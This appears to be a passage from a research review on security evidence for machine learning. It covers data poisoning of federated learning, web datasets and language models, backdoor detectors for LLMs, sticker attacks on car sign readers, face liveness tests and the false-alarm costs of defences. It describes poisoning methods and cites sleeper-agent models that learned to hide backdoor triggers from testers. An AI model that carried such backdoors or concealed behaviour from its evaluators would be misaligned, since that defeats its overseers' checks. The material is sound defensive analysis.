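The figures for handwriting are doubtful because Shejwalkar and colleagues elsewhere give different losses, of about 5 points from false data and 2 points from altered updates. The other two simulations had too few devices for the lower share, 0.01%, to equal even one device. It would be a tenth of a device among the 1,000 used for photographs and half a device among the 5,000 used for shopping records.

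Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust in practice, which seems too generous. A loss of nine points on the shopping records is large, since they argue that even a fall from 85% to between 78% and 82% would matter to a real service. Plain averaging also benefited from the small number of devices in each round. If 0.01% of devices are hostile and the server picks 50 per round, only about 0.5% of rounds include a hostile one. They note that production systems may pick up to 5,000, in which case about 39% of rounds would. With plain averaging, a single altered update can ruin the model if the attacker makes it large enough.

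The evidence for simple defences is stronger. With norm-bounding, a trimmed mean or Multi-krum (which keeps the updates that lie closest to one another), attacks using the realistic shares of hostile devices reduced accuracy by at most one percentage point on any of the three datasets. With 1% of devices hostile, accuracy still fell by less than one point in most settings. Shejwalkar and colleagues also ran the strongest attacks for 5,000 rounds, with 0.1% of devices sending altered updates, to see whether small distortions would add up. Accuracy was unaffected with the trimmed mean and Multi-krum, and fell by less than five points with norm-bounding.

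Norm-bounding takes about as much computing as plain averaging. Multi-krum compares every update with every other, which means about 12.5 million comparisons for 5,000 updates. Limiting how much data each device may contribute also worked well against false data. An operator could therefore get most of the available protection from norm-bounding and a data limit, which both take little computing.

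This result applies to attempts to lower overall accuracy, not to backdoors. Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that mislabelled data can plant a backdoor even when the server uses leading defences. In earlier work they cite, a backdoor in a next-word prediction model trained with plain averaging worked more than 90% of the time.

They also considered federated learning among up to 100 organisations, such as banks or hospitals. False data from a few customers had no effect there, even with plain averaging. They did not test altered updates, which they thought unlikely because an attacker would have to break into a professionally run company and stay there, or a partner would have to breach its contract.

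For attacks on accuracy, this is level 2 evidence, because the attackers adapted to the defences but only in simulation. According to Shejwalkar and colleagues, production systems used only plain averaging in 2021. They could not test on the companies' proprietary data. An operator could go further by applying norm-bounding to real updates in shadow mode and comparing the resulting model with the live one. With more effort, it could enrol its own hostile devices in a separate copy of the training process.

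### Checking that web data have not changed

Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses and captions. Their publishers don't distribute the images because of storage costs, privacy or copyright, so everyone who wants the dataset has to download the images from the original websites. Those websites may have changed since the publisher made the list. In particular, when a domain name's registration lapses, anyone can buy the name and put other images at the old addresses.

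Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found that for $60 a year an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset they studied. To check whether people still downloaded the datasets, they bought six lapsed domains from each one and recorded the requests, without serving any images. They identified more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also trained an image model on a local copy of one dataset in which they had replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total. The model misclassified a chosen picture as intended 60% of the time.

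The defence is the cryptographic fingerprint described in the first section. The download program discards any image that doesn't match its fingerprint. Publishers added fingerprints to six datasets after Carlini and colleagues contacted them. The team also added an optional fingerprint check to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they had recorded.

A fingerprint protects a dataset only if someone checks it. Two older face datasets already had fingerprints, but only one of the six popular download scripts the team examined for each dataset checked them. Three large datasets released after the team first published its findings still had no fingerprints.

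The check also discards a great deal of harmless material, because websites often resize or recompress their images. Carlini and colleagues had the original files for a dataset of 3.3 million images from 2018. By 2023, 2.9 million of the images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their fingerprints. The check would therefore have discarded 1.8 million images, or 62% of those still online. The team searched this dataset for signs that attackers had bought domains and found none. If almost all the changes were harmless, the false positive rate was about the same 62%, far too high for a filter on live traffic. A developer building a dataset can accept a higher rate than a mail service can, because a discarded image harms no user, but losing most of the data is still a serious drawback.

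A fingerprint that tolerates small changes would keep more images, but Carlini and colleagues advise against using one because attackers can craft a poisoned image that matches it.

Fingerprints reach level 3. The team used real data to measure the main side effect of fingerprints, and resistance to swapped images follows from the mathematics. It is unclear how many users turn the check on, or how much discarding images harms a model's performance. The check also doesn't help if an image was already poisoned when the publisher recorded its fingerprint.

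Wikipedia has a related weakness. Its editors usually remove vandalism quickly, but language model developers train on periodic copies of the whole site, and a malicious edit made just before a copy stays in that copy permanently. From past edits, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have got edits into 6.5% of English articles, ignoring the limits and bans that Wikipedia would probably impose. They suggested copying articles in random order, or waiting before releasing a copy so that trusted editors could correct it. Editors had reversed about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so waiting a day would let them correct most of them.

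These estimates use real editing records but do not account for attackers who adapt. An attacker could choose articles that few people watch, or make edits that look reasonable to a human editor. Carlini and colleagues notified Wikipedia, which acknowledged the problem, but they do not report that Wikipedia adopted either measure. They had no comparable solution for general collections of web pages, such as Common Crawl, because these have no trusted original to check against and no editor to correct mistakes.

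### How few poisoned documents are enough?

Researchers used to express the amount of poison as a share of the training data, typically assuming 0.1%. This made large models look safer, because they train on more text and an attacker would have to supply more poison. Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested this assumption by training 72 language models from scratch. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and the largest trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest.

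The backdoor made a model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random words and word fragments. The attack failed with 100 such documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, including the largest, where the poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. Poisoning 0.1% of that text would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

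Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. They repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo, then a commercial model, through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, and any checks OpenAI made on the uploaded data did not stop them. This was close to a test on a production model, but it affected only their own copy.

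Developers therefore can't rely on the volume of clean data to dilute poison. Filtering also has to be very thorough, because if a filter removes 90% of an attacker's documents, the attacker can still get the necessary 250 through by publishing 2,500.

Souly and colleagues put the poisoned documents straight into the training data, so their study doesn't show how well filters work. A filter for low-quality pages might easily catch documents that turn into random text, but fluent ones would probably be harder to catch. A developer could measure this safely by adding harmless marked documents to its raw web data, in the styles an attacker might use, and counting how many reach the training set. Outsiders would learn much more from a published count than from a general statement that the developer filters its data, and the count would be level 3 evidence that doesn't require training a poisoned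 model.

Later training may also weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues gave a model with 6.9 billion parameters a different backdoor, which switched its output from English to German, and then continued training on clean text. The backdoor slowly became less reliable, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They did not test whether backdoors from initial training survive the later stages that turn a raw model into a chatbot, and they consider earlier findings on this inconclusive. They also tested only simple backdoors in models of up to 13 billion parameters, so an attacker might need more poisoned documents to make a larger model do something more complicated.

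### The TrojAI programme

A company that downloads a model usually can't inspect its training data, so it can only examine the model itself. In 2020 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, began a programme called TrojAI to develop ways of finding backdoors in finished models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. In each round, NIST built a set of clean and backdoored models, and research teams submitted detectors without seeing the test models. The rounds covered image classifiers, text classifiers, game-playing programs, malware detectors and, from 2024, language models.

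The teams settled on two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical irregularities in a model's parameters, usually by comparing them with those of models already known to be clean or backdoored. It is fast but works best on small models. Trigger inversion searches for an input that would set off a backdoor. For an image classifier, this might be a small patch that makes the classifier give the same wrong answer for almost any picture. Trigger inversion takes much more computing than weight analysis, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the more successful of the two, especially as the models grew.

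A detector's score was the chance that it would rank a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the language model round of April 2024, the best detectors from four teams scored 1.

However, that round was very small, with a test set of 12 versions of Llama 2 7B, six clean and six backdoored, according to *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (2025). A detector that raises no false alarms on six clean models could still have a false positive rate of up to 39%, and the same limit applies to the miss rate of a detector that catches all six backdoored models. Reese and colleagues also picked each team's best submission by its score on the same test, which tends to make results look better than they are.

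The perfect scores also depended on very reliable backdoors, as NIST had included only those that worked more than 95% of the time. Reese and colleagues tried the four detectors on 12 other models with less reliable backdoors. Performance varied widely, and in the worst case it fell to roughly the level of guessing. A backdoor that works only sometimes may be enough for an attacker who can try a trigger many times or on many users. In an earlier round with smaller question-answering models, less reliable backdoors lowered most detectors' scores only slightly, by less than 0.05.

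False positives were a problem throughout the programme. Clean models often learn shortcuts from their data, such as associating cows with grass, and a detector may flag these as backdoors. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts natural trojans, and point out that an attacker may be able to exploit them too. Flagging one therefore identifies a real weakness, but isn't evidence of tampering. A company also can't tell from a high ranking score where to set the alarm threshold, or how many clean models it would reject at that threshold.

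Detectors often did worse outside the round they were built for. Many were sensitive to how NIST had trained the models, such as the learning rate it used. Teams also needed to do substantial work to adapt a method from images to text. Combining detectors from different teams helped on the main tests, but the benefit varied on other data.

TrojAI also tested ways to remove backdoors, such as retraining a model or deleting parts of it. Some methods made the backdoor succeed less often while preserving most of the model's accuracy, but none could guarantee that it was gone. Ordinary safety training does not reliably remove backdoors either. Reese and colleagues cite Anthropic's experiments with "sleeper agents", language models with planted backdoors. The backdoors survived several kinds of safety training, and adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more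 precisely, which hid the bad behaviour from testers.

TrojAI's results are good-quality level 1 evidence. The hidden test models made it harder for teams to tune their detectors to the answers, but the programme did little testing of backdoors designed to avoid detection. It also didn't cover models with more than seven billion parameters, reasoning models or agents. Reese and colleagues call the situation for large language models a "security crisis", because these models have so many possible inputs and a trigger can be an idea or a turn in the conversation instead of a fixed phrase.

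### Scanners for language models

Newer scanners avoid some of this difficulty by looking for the backdoor's effects instead of trying every possible trigger. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains how one of them, BAIT, works. Suppose a backdoor makes a model reply with a fixed sentence. If BAIT supplies the first token of that sentence after an ordinary prompt, the model will tend to complete the sentence even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries each token in the model's vocabulary after a range of prompts. The continuations normally differ from prompt to prompt, so BAIT flags the model if one token keeps leading to the same continuation.

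BAIT's developers tested it on 153 language models with six types of attack, a much larger test than TrojAI's language model round. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports that BAIT averaged 0.98 on the ranking score that TrojAI used, compared with about 0.61 for earlier methods. But a score of 0.98 means that a clean model still looks more suspicious than a backdoored one 2% of the time, and backdoored models are probably rare. In a library with 1,000 clean models and one backdoored one, about 20 clean models would on average look more suspicious than the backdoored one.

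Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that uses three other signs. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor, and prompting a model with the special markers that normally structure a chat can make it repeat fragments of those examples. The scanner then searches the fragments for possible triggers. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make the reply unusually predictable. In most of the models Microsoft examined, part of the trigger could also set off the backdoor, so the search does not have to find the exact trigger.

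Microsoft tested the scanner on open models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, before and after planting backdoors in them. It calls the false positive rate low but gives no figure, so a company can't estimate how many clean models the scanner would flag. The scanner needs the model's files, so only the developer can run it on most commercial chatbots. It works best when the backdoor produces a fixed reply, and Microsoft found it harder to reconstruct triggers for open-ended behaviour such as writing insecure code. An attacker who knew how the scanner worked could presumably choose such a behaviour. BAIT also looks for a fixed reply, so even running both scanners might miss this kind of backdoor.

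A scan may also produce only a clue. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested its method on a public copy of a sleeper agent whose trigger was a marker containing the word "deployment". The method ranked a group of phrases about deployment as the most suspicious, but none of them set off the backdoor. For another model, whose trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, it pointed to role-play as an archaic character. An investigator could use such clues to decide where to look, but an automatic system that accepts or rejects models would need firmer evidence. Microsoft's finding about partial triggers may still hold, since it concerned pieces of the trigger, not phrases with a similar meaning.

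Other detectors check each prompt while the model is in use. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) presents one called UNMASK, for language models that fill in a text gradually instead of writing it from left to right. On models with no backdoor, it wrongly flagged 5.2% to 7.6% of harmless prompts, over 100 times the rate of Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers in their shadow deployment. A service that receives a million harmless prompts a day would flag at least 52,000 of them. UNMASK might help decide which prompts need a closer check, but a product could not refuse that many requests.

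The evidence for all these scanners is at level 1, because their developers mostly tested them on known kinds of backdoor in small or medium-sized models. Microsoft's scanning service for prominent models in Foundry, its platform for AI developers, looks for ordinary malware in the model's files, not for behaviour learned in training. Neither Microsoft nor TrojAI reports a blind test on a model behind a commercial chatbot. A developer could run one at moderate cost by having one team fine-tune a backdoor into some private copies of its current model and a second team try to identify those copies. Backdoors from fine-tuning may be easier to find than those from initial training, so failing to find them would be more informative than succeeding.

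## What do tests on vehicles and face recognition products show?

Outsiders have attacked commercial products in both fields, but only the face recognition tests measure defences. Published sticker attacks mostly failed against the sign readers in four popular cars, perhaps partly because of a feature that serves a purpose other than security. Independent laboratories regularly test face recognition software meant to detect masks and photographs, and they find very large differences between products, although these tests are also largely static.

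### Three attacks on four cars

Many cars have a camera that reads stop signs and speed limits and shows them to the driver. Researchers have often fooled their own sign-reading models with printed patterns, and *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported consistently fooling one commercial car. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested whether such attacks work on commercial cars in general. They borrowed or rented four of these five recent cars: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. To protect the manufacturers, they don't reveal which car they left out or which result came from which car.

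Wang and colleagues chose three published attacks that had already worked as transfer attacks on physical signs. Each uses stickers meant to stop a car from detecting the sign they are on. The inventors had not released their code, so the team rebuilt the attacks after consulting them, and developed each one on two public models. Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read 25 mph signs, with one car able to read both. This made 30 combinations of attack, public model, car and sign. The team tested each combination by driving past the sign three times at 5 mph, on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons.

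The attack failed every time in 28 of the 30 combinations. It succeeded every time in the other two, which both tested stop sign recognition in the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The published rates were also a poor guide to which attack would work. The attack with the highest published transfer rate, 89.8%, failed against every car, while the one with the lowest, 18.9%, produced one of the two successes.

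With only three drives per combination, an attack that failed every time could still have a true success rate of up to 63%. The low speed may also have helped the cars by giving their cameras more time to detect each sign. Still, 84 failed drives make it unlikely that these attacks work reliably on most of the cars tested.

Part of the gap comes from how researchers counted successful attacks. Earlier researchers usually averaged an attack's success over many camera images. Wang and colleagues counted a success only if the car failed to show the sign when the driver needed it.

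### Cars that remember a sign

To find out why the attacks failed so often, Wang and colleagues parked each car in front of an ordinary sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position, however long that took, whereas ordinary object tracking drops a hidden object within about three seconds.

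A hiding attack on such a car has to work at every moment when the car might detect the sign. If the chances of success at *n* separate moments are *p₁* to *pₙ*, and they are independent, the sign stays hidden with probability

*p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ*

An attack that works 80% of the time at each of five moments therefore hides the sign on only 33% of approaches. Wang and colleagues recalculated earlier results with a measure that accounts for memory. The success rates of some attacks fell from between 50% and 90% to 6.6% or less, even in white-box tests.

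Memory has the opposite effect when an attacker wants the car to see a sign that isn't there, because one success is enough:

*1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)*

If the fake sign has a 20% chance of registering at each of five moments, it registers on 67% of approaches. In the recalculated results, the success rate of one simple attack of this kind rose from below 70% to 98.2%. Wang and colleagues did not try fake signs on the commercial cars, so the low overall success rate they found does not measure that danger.

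Memory can't be the whole explanation for the failed hiding attacks either. The only car without memory resisted all six versions of the stop sign attack, and the only car that attackers fooled had it. Wang and colleagues say only that memory is a potential major factor, and they could not inspect the cars' software to look for others.

Remembering signs is useful in ordinary driving because a new speed limit applies only after the car has passed the sign. The study therefore measured resistance that the cars happened to have, and it can't show how much any defence contributes. Measuring that would require running the same attacks with the feature switched on and off, which an outsider with a rented car cannot do. A manufacturer that doesn't test for this resistance could also remove it in a software update without noticing.

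The tests targeted real products, but the attacks were static, so the results are level 1 evidence about resistance. An attacker who owned the same model of car could keep revising the stickers until they worked.

### Has anyone tested a defence on a real vehicle?

The closest test to this is in *AdROD* (2026), which presents a more robust object detector for autonomous driving. Its developers mounted a camera on a vehicle and approached a stop sign bearing an adversarial patch, starting 20 metres away. They also tested the detector in an outside organisation's vehicle security challenge, on images of a scene with a vehicle moving at 20 km/h. They report that it worked in both settings. Both tests checked whether the software still detected the object, and no car acted on the result.

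Other recent tests are less like real driving. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a training method that its developers tested on photographs of a real speed-limit sign with paper strips attached. Four models each classified the sign from four distances, and they were right in 12 of 16 cases with the defence and 6 of 16 without it. The longest distance was 4.6 metres, whereas Wang and colleagues started their drives about 50 metres from the sign. The developers left testing against attackers who have direct access to the defended model for future work.

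*Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) tested defences on OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system already in use, and found both strengths and limits. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested existing defences against a newer method of generating deceptive signs. Most of them stopped some attacks at high strength, but the researchers judged them impractical for real use. The defence that interfered least with ordinary signs left 97% of them detectable, but it also seemed to give the weakest protection.

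Certified defences are improving but have so far been tested only on datasets. One existing method covers parts of the image with masks, large enough that at least one will hide any patch of a given size, and checks whether the classifier gives the same answer each time. Traffic signs are difficult for this method because a mask can also hide the digits of a speed limit. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) reports that training the classifier on masked signs raised the share of images it was guaranteed to classify correctly despite such a patch from at most 4.8% to between 53.5% and 60%. Even at 60%, two in five images would lack that guarantee, so a car would still need another safeguard.

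None of these projects put a defence into a commercial car's own sign reader. Wang and colleagues point out that defending against hiding attacks might be easier than laboratory results suggest if the sign reader has memory, because the defence would need to reveal the sign only once as the car approaches. They left this for later work.

### How software tells a live face from a copy

When someone opens a bank account on a phone, the bank may ask for a selfie and compare it with an identity document. A fraudster could hold up a photograph of the victim, play a video of them on a tablet, or wear a mask. These are called presentation attacks. Presentation attack detection software, also called liveness detection software, looks for them and is separate from the software that decides whether two faces match.

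Passive detectors examine an ordinary image or video for signs of a copy. Active detectors prompt the user to do something, such as blink or turn their head. Most attackers want to pass as a particular person, but some want to avoid recognition, for example to get past a watchlist.

The common method for testing these detectors is an international standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023). It defines two error rates:

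- The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks of one kind that the detector accepts as genuine. This is the detector's miss rate.
- The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine users that the detector mistakes for attackers. This is its false positive rate.

Testers have to calculate the miss rate separately for each kind of attack. The standard explains why with an example of two systems facing ten kinds of fake. The first always catches nine kinds but never the tenth, so it stops 90% of attacks overall. The second catches 85% of every kind. Despite the first system's higher average, an attacker who discovers its weakness can use the tenth kind to get in every time.

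According to the standard, rates measured with one set of fakes don't apply to another, and a more skilled tester may get a higher miss rate with the same materials. Testing every kind of fake isn't feasible, because there are tens of thousands of possible kinds for fingerprint systems alone.

### NIST's test of 82 algorithms

*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) reports NIST's test of 82 passive algorithms from 45 developers. NIST ran the algorithms on its own computers, using about 20,000 images of attacks and 21,000 of genuine faces that the developers had never seen. All the attacks were publicly known, but NIST did not tell developers which ones it would use. Afterwards it described only the attacks that several developers could detect well, and it still identifies the others by number.

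A detector gives each image a score, and its operator chooses the score at which to raise an alarm. A stricter setting catches more attacks but also rejects more genuine users. The second and third columns below give the share of attacks missed when the detector is allowed to reject at most 1% of genuine images. The last column gives the lowest share of genuine images that any algorithm rejected when allowed to miss at most 1% of attacks. All the figures are for impersonation using still images.

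| Attack | Missed by the best algorithm | Missed by the tenth best | Genuine images rejected if only 1% of attacks get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo or screen, with its frame and the attacker's hands visible | 0% | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| The same images, zoomed in to hide frame and hands | 0.5% | 6% | 0.6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 6% | 0.03% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2% | 42% | 1.2% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 7% | 47% | 6.9% |
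| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 59% | 20% |

In each row, more than 70 algorithms did no better than the tenth best. The best algorithm differed from row to row. One from the company ID R&D led on zoomed-in photographs but missed 42% of type 4 attacks and 42% of type 7 attacks, so its result for photographs alone would seriously mislead a buyer.

The first two rows suggest that many detectors relied partly on the edge of the paper or the fingers holding it, which an attacker can keep out of view by moving the picture closer to the camera. When Ngan and colleagues added the scores of four of the more accurate algorithms, the combination did better than the best single algorithm on every kind of impersonation.

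This test is good level 1 evidence, like TrojAI's tests on hidden models. It had no live users, and it excluded active detectors and detectors that need special hardware.

### Homeland Security's tests with volunteers

The US Department of Homeland Security has run tests closer to real use at a facility in Maryland. In 2024 it tested six active and 15 passive liveness detection systems. According to Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation*, 661 volunteers took selfies on phones, and the department wanted false positive and false negative rates below 3%. No active system met the target for genuine users, with false positive rates from 3.5% to 58.6%, but nine of the 15 passive systems did.

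Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that testers made more than 1,200 attacks, and that two active and two passive systems stopped all of them. The median system missed 2% of attacks with screens and printouts, but one missed 88%. Active systems wrongly rejected 9% of people aged 18 to 45 and 20% of those aged 46 and over, so an average for all users would understate how often older people are rejected.

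The false positive rate also depends heavily on where people take their selfies. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, tested nine commercial passive detectors on images of 634 volunteers. Eight were already in operational use, and the vendors had set all nine to reject about 1% of genuine users. Seven detectors kept the rate below 3% on all three phones tested when staff guided people in office lighting, four did when an app took the picture automatically, and only one did in dim light. One detector rejected nobody in the office but 66% of iPhone users in dim light.

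Howard and colleagues tested paid volunteers rather than customers, but their results are otherwise close to level 3 evidence on side effects. They did not measure missed attacks. Customers choose their own lighting and phones, so the rate of side effects in a vendor's brochure may be far lower than the rate those customers experience.

The department held another round in 2025. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that eight of 12 passive systems rejected few enough genuine users, but only one, from the company Paravision, stopped enough attacks. It missed 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. Of six active systems, three stopped enough attacks and two rejected few enough genuine users. One of those that passed, from Idemia, missed 3.3% of attacks and rejected 4.8% of genuine users. Both rates would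 have failed the 3% limits of 2024, so the number of passes can't be used to judge whether products have improved.

Vendors publicise their better number. *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026), a press release, describes the company's product as the only one of 18 to stop every attack. The results are anonymous, but that description fits an active system that, according to Biometric Update, rejected about 6% of genuine users, just over the 5% limit.

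### Deepfakes that bypass the camera

In all these tests, the attacker shows something to a real camera. In an injection attack, the attacker instead feeds a digital image or video straight into the software, for example through a program that imitates a camera. If the video is a deepfake of the victim, it has no paper edge or silicone surface to detect. A deepfake that responds in real time might also blink or turn its head on request.

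Detecting an injection attack may therefore depend more on confirming that the picture came from a real camera in an untampered device than on studying the face. Ngan and colleagues note that software can't easily tell a virtual camera from a physical one on a personal device. NIST left injection out of its test, and the ISO/IEC standard covers only attacks at the camera. A product with perfect scores on both of that standard's error rates could still accept an injected deepfake, so a buyer needs separate evidence of how it handles injection.

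### Why face recognition has routine tests

Because they share definitions, laboratories and vendors report the same two error rates, and a buyer can ask any vendor for both. A vendor therefore can't easily use a perfect record against attacks to hide the fact that its detector rejects everyone.

Testers also need an agreed set of attacks, which the standard does not supply. Paravision's *Making sense of DHS RIVR PAD in a world of iBeta* explains that iBeta, an accredited American laboratory, defined its own three levels of attack and pass marks, and that these became the industry's usual test. To pass, a product must stop every attack, but it is often allowed to reject up to 15% of genuine users. iBeta's public list shows only that a product passed, and vendors pay for the tests. Paravision prefers the government's comparison, in which it did very well, but it is still right that a pass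 mark can't rank products.

Demand from buyers sustains this testing. Banks and government agencies lose money or security when an impostor gets through, and vendors use test results to win their business. Homeland Security is a potential customer as well as a tester. NIST's digital identity guidelines already include the department's recommendation for a related product, software that checks identity documents.

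Traffic-sign readers have no equivalent testing programme. Face recognition companies give their software to NIST, which can run it on thousands of stored images, while Wang and colleagues had to find cars, put up signs and watch the dashboard. Three drives per sign took over two hours for each car, and 30 would have taken at least ten hours, by which time the light would have changed. A vehicle safety body could still agree on a set of altered signs and report separately how often each car gets altered and ordinary signs wrong. Manufacturers would probably need pressure from buyers or regulators to take part.

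Most tests of face products still use a fixed set of attacks, but fraudsters can adapt. *Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2022) notes that people can attack an online identity check in private, repeatedly and at little cost. Even a miss rate of 1.7% may therefore let a persistent fraudster past the detector, although the face must still match the victim's and the bank may block the account first. The standard already has a clause on repeated testing to find fakes that work. A laboratory could build on it by giving skilled testers a fixed number of days with each product and reporting the highest miss rate they achieve.

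## What do defences cost in accuracy, false alarms and computing?

False alarms are often the biggest drawback of a defence that blocks suspicious inputs. When attacks are rare, false alarms can far outnumber real ones, as in the mail example in the first section. Defences that change the model itself tend to reduce accuracy, increase computing time or both. Some production defences need very little extra computing. The keyed defence in Gmail adds less than a microsecond per file, and Anthropic's latest jailbreak classifiers probably add about 1% to the computing needed to run the model. The best-known methods from the research literature add much more.

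### How rare attacks produce false alarms

A detector's precision is the share of its alarms that are real:

*precision = (a × d) / (a × d + (1 − a) × f)*

where *a* is the share of inputs that are attacks, *d* is the share of attacks that the detector catches, and *f* is its false positive rate.

Suppose a service handles a million inputs a day, 100 of them hostile, and its detector catches 95% of attacks. With a false positive rate of 1%, the detector raises 95 real alarms and 9,999 false ones, so under 1% of alarms are real. With a rate of 0.05%, it raises about 500 false alarms, and about 16% of alarms are real. That lower rate is roughly the share of traffic that Anthropic's classifiers flagged in their shadow deployment. If an analyst needs one minute per alarm, checking a day's alarms takes about 168 hours at the 1% rate and 10 hours at the 0.05% rate.

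Catching all 100 attacks would barely improve precision, which would still be only about 1% at the higher false positive rate. For at least half of the alarms to be real, the detector would have to flag no more than about one harmless input in 10,500.

An operator can also send flagged inputs to a second detector. If, like the first, it caught 95% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless inputs, and the two made independent mistakes, about 90 attacks and 100 harmless inputs would remain flagged, a precision of 47%. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because a harmless input that triggers one detector is likely to trigger another.

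Detectors for AI agents have this problem even when their headline scores are good. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes one that scored 0.879 on the ranking measure that TrojAI used, where 1 is perfect. When its threshold was set to catch 80% of attacks and 2% of the agent's runs were attacks, it raised 12.2 false alarms for every real one. If only 0.1% of runs were attacks, its precision would be 0.4%, or about 250 false alarms for every real one. A second detector scored higher, at 0.936, and its precision was 23.8% when 2% of runs were attacks, or about three false alarms for every real one. But it caught only 68% of attacks, not the intended 80%.

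The false positive rate also depends on which harmless inputs the tester chooses. The first of these detectors flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs and 38.7% of "hard negatives", harmless cases that resemble attacks. A vendor who tests only on easy inputs can therefore report a much lower rate than customers will see.

Thresholds cause a similar difficulty. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) set each detector's threshold to give a 1% false positive rate on the same harmless examples used for the test. The paper acknowledges that this favours the detectors, because a product's operator has to choose the threshold in advance. Even a true rate of 1% may be too high for an agent, which reads many pieces of outside text per task. If it reads 20 and errors are independent, about 18% of harmless tasks will cause at least one false alarm.

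In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested detectors on harmless prompts that resemble prompt injections. One detector had an F1 score above 0.98 on ordinary test data but blocked about a third of harmless security-related prompts taken from public collections. Shire and Kim also tried every threshold on the three detectors they had trained themselves, and no threshold gave both an F1 score of at least 0.95 and a false positive rate of 10% or less on the public prompts.

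They also added harmless lookalikes to the training data, a common remedy. This nearly eliminated false alarms on lookalikes they had prepared themselves, but many remained on the public prompts. They had picked the test prompts to be difficult, so the rate of one in three does not apply to ordinary users. It may be closer to what a security team would see using the product in its daily work.

### What adversarial training costs

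In ordinary training, a developer runs a batch of examples through the model, calculates how to change its parameters to reduce the errors, makes the change and moves on to the next batch. Adversarial training puts a second loop inside this one. Before each change to the model, the developer attacks the batch by repeating

*new input = clip(current input + α × sign(g))*

where *g* is the gradient (the direction that most increases the model's error), α is the size of each step, and *clip* pulls the input back if it has moved too far from the original. The developer then trains the model on the attacked batch.

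Each step of the attack takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so training with a five-step attack takes roughly six times as much computation as ordinary training. The developer can't simply reuse the attacked examples, because the model has changed by the next batch and may have different weaknesses.

An attacker only has to alter the inputs that matter, while the developer has to attack the whole training set many times. *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis (Meyers, 2025), likewise concludes from large experiments that attackers have a computing advantage over defenders. It also reports that developers can improve robustness with cheap, low-precision hardware without losing accuracy.

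The most robust models can also need a lot of extra training data. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, ranks models on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The top model was trained with 300 million synthetic images. It correctly classifies 93.68% of ordinary images and 73.71% under attack. The second-place model scored 75.28% under the leaderboard's standard attack, but a different attack lowered its score to 73.10%.

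Papers on adversarial training usually compare a new model with earlier robust models, which hides how much accuracy the new model loses relative to an ordinary one. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, calculated that loss for 186 models from the leaderboard. Thirty of them classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard benchmark with 1,000 categories. The attacker may change each colour value by up to 4 steps on a 255-step scale, a change that is hard for a person to see.

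On average, these 30 models classified 73.1% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, 8.5 percentage points less than models with the same architecture and ordinary training. Under attack, they classified 46.7% correctly. The most robust of them reached 78.8% on ordinary images and 62.1% under attack. The best ordinary model, which has a different design, reached 91.0% on ordinary images.

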